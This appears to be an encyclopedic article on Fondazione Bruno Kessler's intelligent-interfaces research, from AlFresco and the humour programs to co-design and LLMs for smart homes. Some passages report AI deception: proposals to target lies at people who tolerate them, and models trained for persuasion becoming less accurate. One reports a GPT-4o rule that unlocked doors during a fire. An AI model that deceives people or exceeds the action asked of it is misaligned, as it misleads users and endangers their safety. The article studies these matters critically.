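# Research on intelligent interfaces and human-AI interaction at Fondazione Bruno Kessler

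## The Trento group and the idea of an intelligent interface

Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK) is a research foundation in Trento, in northern Italy. Its twelve research centres cover subjects from radiation sensors to religious studies, and it reports a staff of more than 620. One of its units, Intelligent Interfaces and Interaction (i3), works on human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computer systems. The unit builds digital tools and studies how people use such tools and what they get out of them. An intelligent interface uses AI, such as language processing or a model of the user, to adapt its output or behaviour.

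On the unit's site, FBK lists five research areas: education, smart cities and communities, inclusion, sustainability, and "integrative AI", which means combining AI techniques with methods from other fields to support decisions and social change. The publications listed on FBK's *Massimo Zancanaro*, the staff page of the unit's head, cover narrower topics, such as tools for therapy with autistic children, interactive objects for museums, shared childcare at the workplace, and rules for controlling smart devices. Much of the work involves older adults, children or teachers, and some newer work is about how people regard AI.

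Massimo Zancanaro is also a full professor of computer science at the University of Trento, in the department of psychology and cognitive science, and says he is interested in why people do not use a technology as well as why they do. FBK's organisation chart of 1 February 2026, *Organizzazione 2026* (2026), lists i3, headed by Zancanaro, as one of nine units in the Augmented Intelligence Centre, which Alessandro Sperduti directs. The centre's mission is to use AI to improve human decision making and problem solving, according to FBK's *Augmented Intelligence*. A staff list from November 2021 (FBK, 2021) still had i3 in the Digital Society Center. FBK's *Fondazione Bruno Kessler relaunches AI* (2026) announces two centres for 2027, but this does not obviously affect i3, because both will come out of the Digital Industry centre.

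Several neighbouring units do work that an outsider could easily credit to i3. Marco Guerini heads a unit for language and dialogue technology, Bernardo Magnini one for natural language processing (the use of computers to process ordinary human language), and Bruno Lepri a laboratory for mobile and social computing. All three are in the same centre as i3. FBK's own labels do not always show which unit did the work. Its *#i3* news page includes a guide to ethical AI for public administrations that came from the Digital Commons Lab, a unit of the Digital Society centre.

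### From IRST to FBK

The foundation began as an attempt to get a university for Trento. The province had no legal power over universities, so in 1962 its president, Bruno Kessler, set up a cultural institute, the Istituto Trentino di Cultura (ITC), to create one indirectly (Dalla Torre, Malesardi and Zanoni, 2022). On 21 September 1976 the ITC created an institute for scientific and technological research, IRST. Kessler wanted it to do applied research that would help local industry. The university passed to the Italian state in 1982, and the ITC made research its main activity. A provincial law of August 2005 established FBK, which took over from the ITC on 1 March 2007. Because its parent changed, the same institute appears in the literature as IRST, ITC-irst or FBK-irst, depending on the date.

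AI research began at IRST in the 1980s under its director, Luigi Stringa. Oliviero Stock, a mathematician by training who had specialised in the computer analysis of sentences, arrived from the National Research Council in Rome in 1987 or 1988 (FBK's accounts differ). According to FBK's profile *Oliviero Stock*, he founded the natural language processing group in 1988, headed the division for communication and cognitive technologies from 1993 to 2002, and directed the whole institute from 1997 to 2001. According to FBK's press release *Oliviero Stock, pioneer of artificial intelligence, awarded the Aquila di San Venceslao* (2018), Stock wanted AI that would let machines understand people "rather than forcing people to understand machines".

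Zancanaro joined as a researcher in 1993 and that year published a paper with Stock and Carlo Strapparava on how a computer can keep track of a conversation. According to a curriculum vitae on FBK's transparency site, Zancanaro led a research unit of 12 to 15 people from 2008. Other researchers also moved from work on language to work on interaction. Nadia Mana, at the institute since 1996, worked on recorded dialogues for a speech translation system in the early 2000s. According to FBK's page *Nadia Mana*, Mana now works mainly on designing and evaluating interactive technology with its users.

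i3 descends from Stock's group in people and interests, but it did not take up all of his work. *Stock, Oliviero*, in the bibliography ML Anthology, lists eleven conference papers. Zancanaro co-wrote one of them, the 1993 paper on conversation. Strapparava co-wrote the papers about humour, including those on the joke generator HAHAcronym, and Guerini and Fabio Pianesi co-wrote those on the ethics of persuasion. Zancanaro's other work with Stock was on museums, group conversation and storytelling between people on two sides of a conflict. This division is a fair guide to who did what, though not a perfect one, since Stock's persuasion project of 2012 to 2017, PerTe, covered both language and small groups.

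### AlFresco

AlFresco, Stock's best-known early system, is an example of an intelligent interface. Stock presented it at two AI conferences in 1991. It was a program for people interested in fourteenth-century Italian frescoes, and it ran on a workstation connected to a videodisc of images and a touch screen. Users could type a sentence, click on a button in a text or touch part of a picture, in any combination.

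In one session the user types a request to hear about the painter Ambrogio Lorenzetti, and AlFresco composes a short text and displays it with buttons. The user clicks on the name of the art critic Argan, reads a comment on Lorenzetti's *Annunciation*, and clicks again to bring up the fresco on the touch screen. Apart from the composed text, the exchange so far resembles ordinary hypertext, in which readers follow links from page to page. Then the user touches a figure in the fresco and types "Who is this person?" AlFresco answers that it is the Madonna. The user then uses the buttons to open another Lorenzetti fresco, *The Effects of Good Government*, and types "What is the town?" AlFresco replies that it is Siena.

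That last question makes no sense by itself, because there is no town in the *Annunciation* and the user never typed the name of the second fresco. AlFresco could answer because it kept a single record of the exchange, which treated clicks and touches the same way as typed sentences. Even a picture that the user had put on the screen became part of the context for the next question.

One part of AlFresco's knowledge base defined kinds of things, and the other described particular things. The program also built a model of the user during each session. Part of the model recorded what the user had already read or seen, or probably knew, and the program used this to work out what the user intended by a request. Another part estimated the user's interests with a network of topics, in which activity at one topic could raise or lower activity at others. The program drew on this network when composing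 a reply, which could be a description, a picture or directions on a map. It chose among these by classifying the information it had to convey and matching it to a suitable medium. Stock (1997) explained in *Intelligent Interfaces for the Exploration of our Cultural Heritage* that the system was also meant to promote other works that might appeal to the user, which gave it a use for the estimate of interests beyond answering the user's question.

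The inferences could be wrong, and the designers planned for that. Suppose the user asks for a painting by Giotto in the Scrovegni chapel, and AlFresco shows the *Flight into Egypt*. The user asks for a painter influenced by the master, and AlFresco names Lorenzetti. The user touches the child in the picture, asks who it is, and is told it is the infant Jesus. The user then asks "Where was born?" Italian leaves out the pronoun, so the question could grammatically refer to Jesus, Giotto or Lorenzetti. AlFresco takes it to be about Jesus and answers "Bethlehem".

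If the user meant Giotto, a purely verbal system would need further dialogue to correct the misunderstanding. AlFresco instead drew the structure of the dialogue on the screen. A single line joined a question to an earlier one about the same subject, and a double line joined it to an earlier question whose answer it referred to. The user could see that the program had attached the birthplace question to the wrong turn, and could move the link by hand. Linking it to the question about the master's influence with a single line gave Giotto's birthplace, while a double line gave Lorenzetti's, because Lorenzetti was the answer to that question.

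AlFresco's design addressed a weakness in each of the two usual ways of looking things up. A question-answering program does the searching itself but suits people who already have a definite question, while hypertext suits people who are browsing but leaves them to find their own way through the links. Most people looking at art have some definite questions and also browse, and AlFresco let them switch between asking the program to search and exploring for themselves without starting over.

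Stock's 1997 article reports that the team had demonstrated the AlFresco prototype widely, but it gives no measurements of whether people learned more with it, or enjoyed it more, than with a catalogue. AlFresco is therefore best taken as a working demonstration of an idea. Wolfgang Wahlster, a German AI researcher who worked with Stock for years, called it a "seminal landmark" in *Laudatio for Oliviero Stock as a DFKI Fellow* (2019), but praise at an award ceremony is weak evidence of how good it was in use. Wahlster also described the input as speech combined with gestures, although Stock described typed sentences and touch.

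### From the workstation to the museum

Stock did not think a screen could replace the original work of art, and by 1997 the group had moved on to guides for visitors inside a museum. A prototype for the museum in Rovereto used infrared signals to locate a visitor who carried a handheld computer. It chose what to present based on the visitor's requests, position and route so far, and on a model of the visitor's interests and knowledge. The European project HIPS, which began that June, added text composed to fit the visit as it unfolded. PEACH followed in 2001, and then a joint project with the University of Haifa, which included an installation at the Hecht archaeological museum. Stock has since argued that such a guide should consider a visitor's tiredness and mood as well as tastes, and should negotiate with the visitor over what not to miss without imposing an agenda. People mostly visit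 museums with family or friends, so the later systems were also meant to get groups talking, for example through a drama played in scenes across the visitors' phones.

With that last step, the guides began to influence their users as well as inform them. Systems built to change what people think or do are called persuasive technology. The group's table for a museum café is a mild example, designed to steer visitors towards discussing what they had just seen. Stock has asked which subtle means of influence are ethically acceptable in an interface, and the language researchers later put versions of this question to experimental participants.

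### Designing with users, and testing the result

AlFresco began with an idea about language and computing, whereas i3 now describes its work as starting from users. It names two approaches. User-centred design is a repeated cycle of studying users, building a design and testing it with them. A team making a museum guide this way would watch visitors, build a rough version, see where people got lost, and revise it. In co-design, also called participatory design, future users help to shape the technology as well as test it. Visitors and museum staff might decide with the researchers whether to make a guide, a game or a table in the café.

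Neither approach can show that the finished system works better than an alternative. People who helped make a tool may like it for that reason, and visitors who enjoy a new guide might have enjoyed the old one just as much. Showing that a system is better requires a comparison, and there are two basic ways to set one up.

The first method is to compare separate groups, known as a between-participants design. For example, researchers could randomly assign twenty museum visitors to an adaptive guide and twenty to a fixed recording, then give everyone the same quiz. Each visitor uses only one guide, so their experience of one can't affect their response to the other. But visitors differ a great deal to begin with, and some already know who Giotto was. Random assignment stops these differences from systematically favouring either guide, but they still add a lot of noise to the averages.

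The alternative is a within-participants design, in which the same people try every condition. Each visitor uses the adaptive guide in one room and the recording in another, and the researchers calculate the difference between that visitor's two scores. The visitor's own characteristics affect both scores equally, so they don't affect the difference.

Having each person try both guides can make the comparison much more precise. Scores vary partly because of lasting differences between people (variance P) and partly because of everything else, such as luck with the questions (variance E). In the simplest case, with n people in each of two separate groups, the difference between the group averages has variance 2(P + E)/n. With n people who each try both guides, it is 2E/n. If P is three times E, twenty people who try both guides give as precise an answer as two groups of eighty.

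When the same people go through both conditions, however, the first can affect the second. Visitors get tired, or learn what kind of question is on the quiz. Researchers partly deal with this by counterbalancing: half the participants meet the conditions in one order and half in the other. This spreads the effects of practice and fatigue evenly, but participants still remember the first condition. Someone who has judged whether it is acceptable for a human to tell a particular lie, and then gets the same question about a computer, can see what the experimenters are comparing and may answer so as to look consistent. Someone who has already found out that a piece of advice was bad cannot judge it again without that knowledge. In such cases separate groups are often safer, even though the study then needs many more people. Some experiments combine the two designs, with separate groups for one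 factor and repeated measurements for another.

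## Programs that write jokes and persuasive messages

AlFresco and the museum guides used language mainly to inform. People also use it to amuse and persuade one another, and Stock's group worked on both. They built a program to produce humour and asked students whether its output was funny. They also ran experiments on which ways of influencing people are acceptable.

### Making fun of acronyms

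Computational humour is the generation or recognition of humour by computer. Programs that generate jokes mostly draw on incongruity theory, which traces humour to a clash between what people expect and what occurs. *Computational research and the case for taking humor seriously* (Cowie, 2023) describes a more detailed version from linguistics, in which a joke leads the listener to pair off the parts of two things that mostly match, and one pair turns out to be badly wrong. A program can apply this by keeping most of a familiar phrase and changing the rest so that it clashes.

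*HAHAcronym* (Stock and Strapparava, 2005) describes a program that makes jokes with acronyms. It gives an existing acronym a mocking new meaning, and it invents acronyms for ideas that a user supplies. The program came out of the first European project on computational humour. Stock and Strapparava chose acronyms because they could finish the work in less than a year, largely with existing language tools.

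Suppose the user enters "FBI", for "Federal Bureau of Investigation". The program first parses the phrase, which means working out its grammar: "Bureau" is the main noun, and the other words qualify it. It then decides what to keep. Here it keeps "Bureau", so the phrase still sounds like the name of an agency. For each word it is willing to change, it looks for substitutes with the same initial letter, using several kinds of rule:

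- It looks for words from an opposed subject field. The institute had already extended WordNet, a large database of English word meanings, by labelling meanings with fields such as medicine or architecture. For HAHAcronym the team added a list of fields that clash, such as religion and technology.
- It prefers words that preserve the rhyme and rhythm of the original.
- For adjectives, it uses opposites and other relations of meaning recorded in WordNet. It also has a dictionary of exaggerated adjectives and adverbs.

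The result is "Fantastic Bureau of Intimidation". "Intimidation" has the same first letter, ending and number of syllables as "Investigation", and people might suspect the FBI of it. "Fantastic" probably came from the dictionary of exaggerations. The opposed fields are easier to see in "Mythical Institute of Theology", the program's version of MIT, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Inventing an acronym is harder, because there is no familiar phrase to distort. The user gives the program a main concept and an attribute, such as "tutoring" and "intelligent". The program looks for a dictionary word that is ironic in relation to them, then must find a word for each letter while keeping the phrase grammatical and roughly on the subject. For intelligent tutoring it produced FAINT, "Folksy Acritical Instruction for Nescience Teaching". FAINT is quite a witty choice, but the expansion is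 hard to understand.

Thirty American university students rated 80 reworked acronyms and 80 new ones on a five-level scale from very funny to not funny. Almost 70% of the reworked acronyms were funny enough to count as successes. When the program chose words at random, using its grammar rules but not its humour rules, the figure was under 8%. The success rate for the new acronyms was 53%.

The gap between 70% and 8% is too large to blame on the small panel, so the rules clearly had an effect. But random words were a weak baseline. Stock and Strapparava had also biased the program towards food, religion and sex, so some of the laughs may have come from rude words rather than incongruity. Random words from those same fields would have been a better baseline, and jokes written by people would have been better still. Cowie mentions a test of this sort for Jape, an earlier program that wrote punning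 riddles, in which children found its best riddles about as amusing as those in children's joke books. HAHAcronym won a jury's special prize in an acronym contest meant for humans, run by the Italian broadcaster RAI, though juries sometimes give special prizes for novelty.

Strapparava also worked on recognising humour. In *Learning to Laugh (Automatically)*, Mihalcea and Strapparava (2006) trained programs to tell 16,000 one-line jokes from other short sentences. Accuracy ranged from 79.15% when the other sentences were ordinary ones on similar subjects to 96.95% when they were Reuters headlines, compared with 50% for guessing. The gap suggests that the programs were partly recognising genre and vocabulary.

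None of these programs understood jokes in any broad sense. Stock and Strapparava acknowledged in *Getting Serious About the Development of Computational Humor* (2003) that deep modelling of humour in all its facets was not near. Language models have since made the hand-built rules unnecessary for producing jokes. *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (Wu, Weber and Müller, 2025) compared memes made by people, by people working with a language model, and by the model alone. Raters gave the model's own memes the highest average scores for humour, creativity and shareability, but people made the funniest individual memes. This comparison was much harder than HAHAcronym's, although memes are also short, formulaic jokes.

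### Lies, guilt and the runaway trolley

Most earlier work on the ethics of persuasive technology relied on general principles, such as the well-known rule that designers should never try to persuade others of anything they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves. It also tended to judge the action that the system was trying to bring about. In *Is it morally acceptable for a system to lie to persuade me?*, Guerini, Pianesi and Stock (2014) studied the message itself. They asked which persuasion strategies, meaning kinds of persuasive message, people find morally acceptable, and whether it matters that the persuader is a machine. Such judgments do not establish which strategies are right.

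They adapted the trolley problem, a standard thought experiment in moral philosophy. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it to a track where it will kill one. Most people find this acceptable. Far fewer accept pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, even though one person dies and five survive in both cases. Most people do accept the push in a "catastrophic" version, where it prevents an explosion that would spread a virus and kill half the world's population.

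Guerini and colleagues added a persuader to the footbridge story. In their version, Alex is standing next to the large man when the stationmaster or an intelligent surveillance system shouts over the intercom to push him. The plain argument is that the man will die but his body will save the five. Both emotional appeals repeat this argument. The positive one adds that Alex will be a hero, and the negative one adds that Alex will feel guilty for life if the five die. The lie is that the man's weight will trigger an electronic brake and that he cannot die from such a fall.

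The participants were 124 psychology students in northern Italy, 94 of them women. Each student read about only one persuader, human or machine, but judged all twelve combinations of scenario and strategy. With two persuaders this makes 24 conditions. For each story the students answered yes or no to whether it was morally acceptable for the persuader to use those words, knowing that the persuader was aware one person would die. These are the percentages of "yes" answers that Guerini and colleagues report:

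| Strategy | Bystander | Footbridge | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain argument | 60 | 43 | 65 | 57 |
| Lie | 62 | 40 | 61 | 55 |
| Positive emotion | 44 | 35 | 31 | 37 |
| Negative emotion | 23 | 22 | 29 | 24 |

The low scores for emotion are striking because the emotional messages contained the whole plain argument. Adding one sentence about being a hero lowered the score by about 20 percentage points, and adding one about guilt lowered it by about 33. The message that used a lie scored about as well as the truthful one.

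Guerini and colleagues also looked for patterns in which answers went together. One pattern was a general readiness to accept persuasion. Another contrasted lies with plain arguments. The similar averages therefore don't show that the students did not care about truth, because they partly hide a disagreement between students who were comfortable with lies and students who were comfortable with plain arguments.

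*Ethical Dilemmas for Adaptive Persuasion Systems* (Stock, Guerini and Pianesi, 2016) explains the preference for the lie in terms of liability. If Alex hears the true argument and pushes the man, Alex has knowingly killed someone, whereas if Alex believes the lie, the responsibility stays with the liar. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because the students judged acceptability and not blame. They might have thought that the lie was kinder to Alex, or that saving five lives justified lying. A follow-up study could ask participants how responsible Alex and the persuader each are, and check whether the answers predict who accepts the lie.

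### Does it matter that the persuader is a machine?

Guerini and colleagues found no significant difference between the stationmaster and the surveillance system. They suggest that people judge the act of persuasion more than the persuader, or hold machines to the same moral obligations as humans. In the later paper, they make the stronger claim that people do not judge persuasion by machines differently.

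The data do not support a claim that strong. Average acceptance was 40% for the first persuader and 45% for the second, but each was tested on different students, so differences between students add noise to the comparison. If the two groups were equal in size and individual students' acceptance rates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, which is a reasonable guess, the 95% confidence interval would run from about four points in favor of the first persuader to fourteen in favor of the second. A fourteen-point difference would matter. To show that the two persuaders are nearly equal, the researchers would have had to decide in advance how small a difference counts as negligible, and then recruit enough people to rule out anything larger.

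A second study, with a crowdsourced sample of 237 people in the United States, confirmed most of the results about scenarios and strategies, including the high ranking of lies, and found no effect of age or gender. Stock and colleagues take the agreement between the two samples as evidence that the results are to some extent independent of culture. The samples support only a weak version of that claim, since Italy and the United States are a narrow selection of the world's cultures. In their summary of the two studies, they attribute the finding of no human-machine difference only to the Italian one.

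In response to a general question, 81% of the American participants agreed that they found it morally unacceptable for a machine to persuade people. This view did not predict how participants judged the particular cases. Stock and colleagues call it a "prejudice" and conclude that it plays no part in how people assess real persuasive systems.

The general question probably brought advertising and scams to mind, whereas the stories were about saving lives. People can dislike persuasion by machines in general and accept it to save people from a runaway trolley without contradicting themselves. The statistical test was also weak, because 81% of the 237 people agreed with the statement, which left only about 45 to compare them with. Nobody in either study assessed a real persuasive system.

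Participants also judged a lie told to someone else, Alex, and people may feel differently about a lie told to them, especially one about their health or money. Even if they felt the same, majority acceptance would not make lying permissible, and the 45% who rejected the lies might have had better reasons.

### Fitting the message to the person's morals

Stock and colleagues sorted the American participants into three groups. The first (33%) saw no positive moral value in persuasion by machines. The second (38%) was neutral about persuasion in general but relatively tolerant of lies. The third (29%) was very positive about persuasion and preferred plain argument.

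The researchers propose that a persuasive system could use such differences to choose its strategy. Their example is a doctor who would resent an emotional appeal to live more healthily but would welcome new medical evidence. Adapting to the doctor seems harmless and even considerate, but the same procedure would direct lies at the 38% who tolerate them. People who tolerate a lie to a stranger in an emergency have not thereby consented to being deceived themselves. In the 2014 paper, Guerini and colleagues also suggested maximising the impact of persuasion by targeting people who score high on acceptance, which serves the persuader more than the person being persuaded.

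A more defensible version would use people's attitudes only to rule strategies out. The system would never make emotional appeals to someone who objects to them, but it would also not lie to someone just because they tolerate lying. Telling people which strategy a system is using would help as well, but both papers cite research in which this made persuasion less likely to succeed, which gives designers a reason not to do it.

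Language models have made these questions practical. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion raised the models' persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting by as much as 27%. Personalising the messages had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The study measured changes of opinion, not moral acceptability, but it suggests that tailoring may be less of a worry than Guerini and colleagues' proposal implies. It also suggests that a system can mislead people even if nobody chose lying as a strategy.

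### Prompting a group conversation

Zancanaro's side of the group worked on gentler forms of persuasion. In *Formative evaluation of a tabletop display meant to orient casual conversation*, Stock, Zancanaro and colleagues (2009) reported that the museum café table had a moderate effect on group behaviour. A later system was meant to balance how much each person took part.

In 2013 Schiavo, a doctoral student supervised by Zancanaro, described the plan for this "conversation table" in *Socially-Aware Interfaces for Supporting Collocated Interaction*. Kinect depth sensors would track people's gaze and head movements, and the system would also track who was speaking. From these signals it would estimate, for example, whether one person was dominating the conversation. It would then send prompts to particular people through displays at the edge of their attention.

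*Overt or subtle?* (Schiavo, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2014) compared overt prompts, which recommended a social action in text, with subtle prompts, which conveyed the same recommendation implicitly. As long as participants understood how the prompts worked, they considered the subtle ones more useful and a better influence on the group. In a later article on two studies, Schiavo and colleagues reported that subtle prompts presented as attractive animations also seemed less intrusive than text, and that attitudes to the system varied with personality.

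An animation can't influence people who can't interpret it, so the designers had to explain it. In a related study of brainstorming, *Ambient Influence for Promoting Balanced Participation in Group Brainstorming*, Schiavo and Mencarini found that people were more accepting of the system when they knew its strategy. Telling people how a system tries to persuade them therefore need not make it less persuasive, at least when they share the goal. But people's feeling that a prompt was useful is weaker evidence than a measured change in who talks, and more equal talking does not guarantee better decisions.

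Researchers now use language models as facilitators that can respond to both what people say and how they behave. Alsobay et al. (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, argue that the low cost of such models could make facilitation available to many more groups. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups decide how to divide donations between charities. One version of the facilitator has a list of common problems, such as one-word answers or drifting off topic, and may speak only when it detects one. Its instructions are to help the group reach consensus without leading, persuading or introducing ideas.

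## Designing technology with older adults, children and teachers

When designers tried the conversation table with groups, they learned that people preferred subtle prompts only if they understood them. Such findings are the usual argument for involving users in design, but doing so takes time. In the talk abstract *Human-Centered AI*, Zancanaro (2024) called user-centred design "of paramount importance" for AI-based technologies, but conceded that it is debatable how to put the approach into practice and whether the results are worth the effort. Zancanaro proposed making user-centred design an attitude of the whole team, with practices flexible enough to suit different projects.

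i3's projects for older adults, children and teachers give some evidence on this, but "involving users" meant different things in different projects. Some people helped to decide what to build, and others only tried out a device that the researchers had already made.

### A familiar table for older people

Leonardi, Mennecozzi and colleagues (2008) argue in *Designing a Familiar Technology For Elderly People* that older people struggle with technology mostly because nobody designed it for them. Many can see what a device would do for them but think it would take too much effort to learn. Its conventions come from a culture they did not grow up in. The researchers proposed "familiarity-based design", which translates those conventions into things that people who grew up before computers already know.

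MOBITABLE is a touch-screen table meant to reduce social exclusion (Leonardi, Pianesi and Zancanaro, 2010). Its interface did not use the usual windows, menus and mouse. People moved things around on the screen with their fingers, and images of familiar real-world things showed what each function did. Animations drew attention to things that had happened while nobody was using the table.

Thirteen older volunteers had a MOBITABLE at home for three months, and the team put two more tables in local community centres. Leonardi and colleagues concluded that the data confirmed the power of familiarity-based design. Three months is long enough for some of the novelty to wear off, so this was a better test than a short laboratory session. But every home had the same table, so the trial could not show that familiarity was the reason it worked well for people. They might have done just as well with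 any large touch screen and a helpful research team. The most isolated older people are also unlikely to volunteer for such a trial.

Familiarity-based design later grew into a way of organising whole communities. *Familiarity-based design in communities* (Leonardi, Pianesi and Zancanaro, 2010) describes a version in which designers first identify everyone with an interest in the project, then use focus groups and meetings to agree on who does what. Social workers keep the older participants motivated, and policy makers prepare the ground for political decisions. Groups of users take part at every stage, from working out the requirements to testing the system, which makes this much closer to co-design than lending people a finished table.

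The process also makes evaluation harder because it makes participants' praise less informative. The organisers hold events to give participants a sense of ownership and of belonging to a pioneering team, which may keep them involved for longer, and hope that they will vouch publicly for the project's success.

In an earlier project, Gabrielli, Jameson and colleagues (2008) installed a computerised card table at a senior citizens' centre, where 42 regular visitors took part over four weeks (*Single-User Tabletop Card Game System for Older Persons*). A simple on-screen character played the opponent. The setting was tougher because the visitors also played ordinary card games there, so anyone who found the machine dull had an obvious alternative.

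### Children who play together, and children who read with a voice

From about 2011 to 2016, i3 worked with Eynat Gal, Patrice Weiss and Nirit Bauminger-Zviely, researchers in Israel, on touch tables for autistic children. The games required joint action, so a child could not complete them alone, and an adult also had a role. Among the papers FBK lists, *Three Around a Table* (2011) is about the facilitator's role in this kind of training, and a 2013 article in *Autism* by Bauminger-Zviely and colleagues is about using collaborative technologies at school to increase the social engagement of children with high-functioning autism.

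Requiring joint action is a good way to get children to practise cooperating, but it makes their cooperation at the table weak evidence of learning, because the game will not continue until both children act. A convincing test would have to observe them afterwards, for example when they draw or play together without the table. It would also need a comparison group that spent as much time with the same adult doing something else, because the adult's attention might account for much of any improvement.

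For children with reading difficulties, i3 and the University of Trento's psychology department made a read-aloud tool called Gary. Ordinary read-aloud software keeps reading even if the child has lost their place, so the child may hear one sentence while looking at another. Gary is meant to keep the child's attention on the written words so that hearing and reading support each other.

The researchers tested Gary with 40 children aged 8 to 10, half of whom had a diagnosis of dyslexia. FBK reported that reading comprehension scores improved by 24% on average. That would be a large gain for a child who struggles with schoolbooks, but FBK does not specify the comparison in its summary. If the baseline was silent reading, much of the benefit might come from simply hearing the text, whereas a gain over ordinary read-aloud software would be due to the way Gary handles attention. Comparing dyslexic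 children with typical readers can show who benefits most, but not which part of the tool helps them.

### Teachers as programmers

Therapists and teachers often know what a particular child needs, but few of them can program. Trigger-action rules, which are instructions of the form "when this happens, do that", are meant to let non-programmers control a device. i3 and the University of Bari used them for SMARTER, a box for teaching arithmetic in primary school.

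The first SMARTER was a cardboard box with five slots, into which children put tiles standing for quantities and mathematical symbols. The box detected the tiles and responded with a light or a sound. The slots had different shapes, which showed children where each kind of tile went but also limited the exercises a teacher could set. *SMARTER Than Before* (Andrao, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2023) describes a second version whose slots were all the same, which gave children less guidance but let teachers invent more games. The new box was also smaller, so that several could fit on a school desk.

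Teachers write the rules by choosing phrases from menus on a website called SENSATION. Each rule can have three parts: an event, which happens at a moment; a state, which lasts for a while; and an action. The website originally put the action first. Margherita Andrao, a doctoral student supervised by Zancanaro, describes a pilot the team later ran with five teachers in a thesis, *Language and Mental Models in Trigger-Action Programming* (Andrao, 2025). The teachers looked for two mistakes planted among eleven rules. Two teachers checked the rules one at a time and found neither mistake. The other three considered how the rules worked together, and each found at least one. When writing their own rules, the teachers who thought about the state of the board also did better than those who thought mainly about the lights. The team therefore reversed the order so that teachers would start with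 the state.

A rule in the new order looks like this, with the wording slightly simplified:

> While slot 2 holds a 7 and slot 4 holds a 9, when someone puts "<" in slot 3, turn on the green light.

The box checks the "while" part of a rule at the moment the "when" part happens, which is easy to miss. A teacher who reads the rule as a sequence of steps might add "while slot 3 is empty", meaning that the slot is empty before the child fills it. That rule can never turn on the light, because slot 3 is no longer empty by the time the box detects the tile.

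Even the correct rule misses some true statements. A child who puts down 7, then "<", then 9 gets no green light, because slot 4 was still empty when the "<" went in.

### How the teachers pictured the rules

In *"React", "Command", or "Instruct"?*, Andrao, Gini and colleagues (2025) studied how teachers think about such rules by asking 28 primary school teachers to think aloud while writing them. All were women from schools in northern Italy, and none had used a formal programming language. Each teacher watched a video of an exercise and then wrote rules to make the box show green for correct answers and red for wrong ones. She did this twice, once for comparing numbers and once for subtraction.

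She also used a different set of phrases each time. The concrete set named particular tiles and slots, as in the rule above. The abstract set used general descriptions, such as "the last tile placed is a digit tile". An abstract rule can cover many sums but is easier to misunderstand. Some teachers took "last tile" to mean the tile furthest to the right.

Technical problems ruled out three recordings. In the other 25, the researchers found three mental models, which they call metaphors, and one had two versions. They also scored each rule as 0%, 50% or 100% correct.

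| How the teacher pictured the task | Showed it at some point | Mainly relied on it | Average correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command: give the box every step in order | 21 | 8 | 33% |
| React: the box responds to an event | 17 | 2 | 76% |
| Instruct: set the box an assignment, like a pupil | 10 | 2 | 45% |
| Instruct: imagine what a child will do | 13 | 1 | 83% |

The other twelve teachers had no main approach. "Command" was the most common picture and the least useful. Teachers who held it tried to write a rule for every tile, even where they wanted nothing to happen, and one did not understand why the website kept prompting them about the light. Imagining a child worked better because it matches the structure of a rule. The exercise on the board is the state, and the child's move is the event. The 83% probably comes from a single teacher, though, so it is only a promising lead. A website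 could follow it up by prompting teachers with "What is already on the board?" and then "What does the child do?"

Teachers also had mistaken ideas about what computers can do. One expected the light to go off without a rule to turn it off. Another wondered whether the program knew what "×" and "=" meant.

Teachers averaged 58% correct with the concrete phrases and 38% with the abstract ones. The order of the phrases also seemed to matter. Teachers who began with the abstract phrases scored about 46% on them, then 63% on the concrete ones. Those who began with the concrete phrases scored about 47%, then 31% on the abstract ones. Andrao infers that starting with the harder, abstract phrases made teachers try several ways of thinking, while starting with the concrete ones let them settle into a habit that didn't work for the abstract ones.

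An explanation without any effect of order fits the scores equally well. The four averages would be the same if the concrete phrases were about 16 points easier and the teachers who happened to get the abstract phrases first were about 15 points better at the task. With only about a dozen teachers in each group, a 15-point difference could easily be luck. The recordings do give Andrao's explanation some support, because six of the seven teachers who visibly learned to think in terms of "react" had started with the abstract phrases.

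Some of the confusion may come from the word "when". In another of Andrao's experiments, 82 people judged whether Italian phrases described an event or a state. They recognised events over 90% of the time if the phrase began with "as soon as", but less than half the time if it began with a general word such as "when" and had an ordinary verb. SENSATION used "when" for events, but RuleCraft, a newer website from the same group, uses "as soon as".

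### Asking a language model instead

A language model could let people state a rule in their own words instead of using menus. Andrao and researchers at the Polytechnic University of Milan tried this with ChatGPT for home automation. In the first study, which began in late 2023, they gave 34 complete but ambiguous instructions to GPT-4, and it wrote correct code for 32. They also asked it to list the ambiguities. It listed 237, and its code left roughly two-thirds of them unresolved.

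Many of the 237 were quibbles, such as what to do if the fireplace is already lit, but others mattered. For one instruction, GPT-4 pointed out that "darkness" was vague, but its code didn't let the user set how dark it had to be. Code counted as "correct" if it was a working version of the instruction, even if it didn't do what the person had in mind.

In the second study (2024), 14 adults with intellectual disabilities watched short cartoons and told an imaginary smart home what to do. Educators who worked with them helped choose the cartoons, a modest form of co-design that shaped the experiment rather than a product. GPT-4o produced code that would work in practice for 37 of the 56 instructions that counted as rules, and it captured the intended meaning of 27. The second figure is uncertain because three outside judges decided what each rule meant, and all three agreed on only 17. The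 safety problems are clearer. When one person asked for a warning if the house was on fire, the code also unlocked the doors and opened the windows, which could be dangerous in a real fire.

The model can ask questions to clear up misunderstandings, but they have to be about what it misunderstood. GPT-4o generated 363 questions about rules it had misunderstood, and only 15% concerned the misunderstanding. In a pilot in January 2025, a version that asked up to five questions about each instruction, one at a time, helped four people with intellectual disabilities, each with a parent, produce more precise instructions. But users can still approve a rule that isn't what they want. One participant tends to pick the last option when a question is about durations, according to her parent, and another participant's parent overruled their child's answer.

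Newer models would write better code, but they still would not have the information a user leaves out. *AdaHome* (2026) tests smart-home assistants on 90 commands. Thirty are ambiguous, and for these it accepts several outcomes because the right one depends on the user's preferences. Another language model judges whether each outcome suits the command and the state of the devices. This is a reasonable way to score an assistant, but it cannot replace asking the person who lives in the home.

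### Whether the effort pays

This supports Zancanaro's view that user-centred design is especially important for AI. Code can pass a technical check and still do something the user did not want, and often only the user can recognise the problem.

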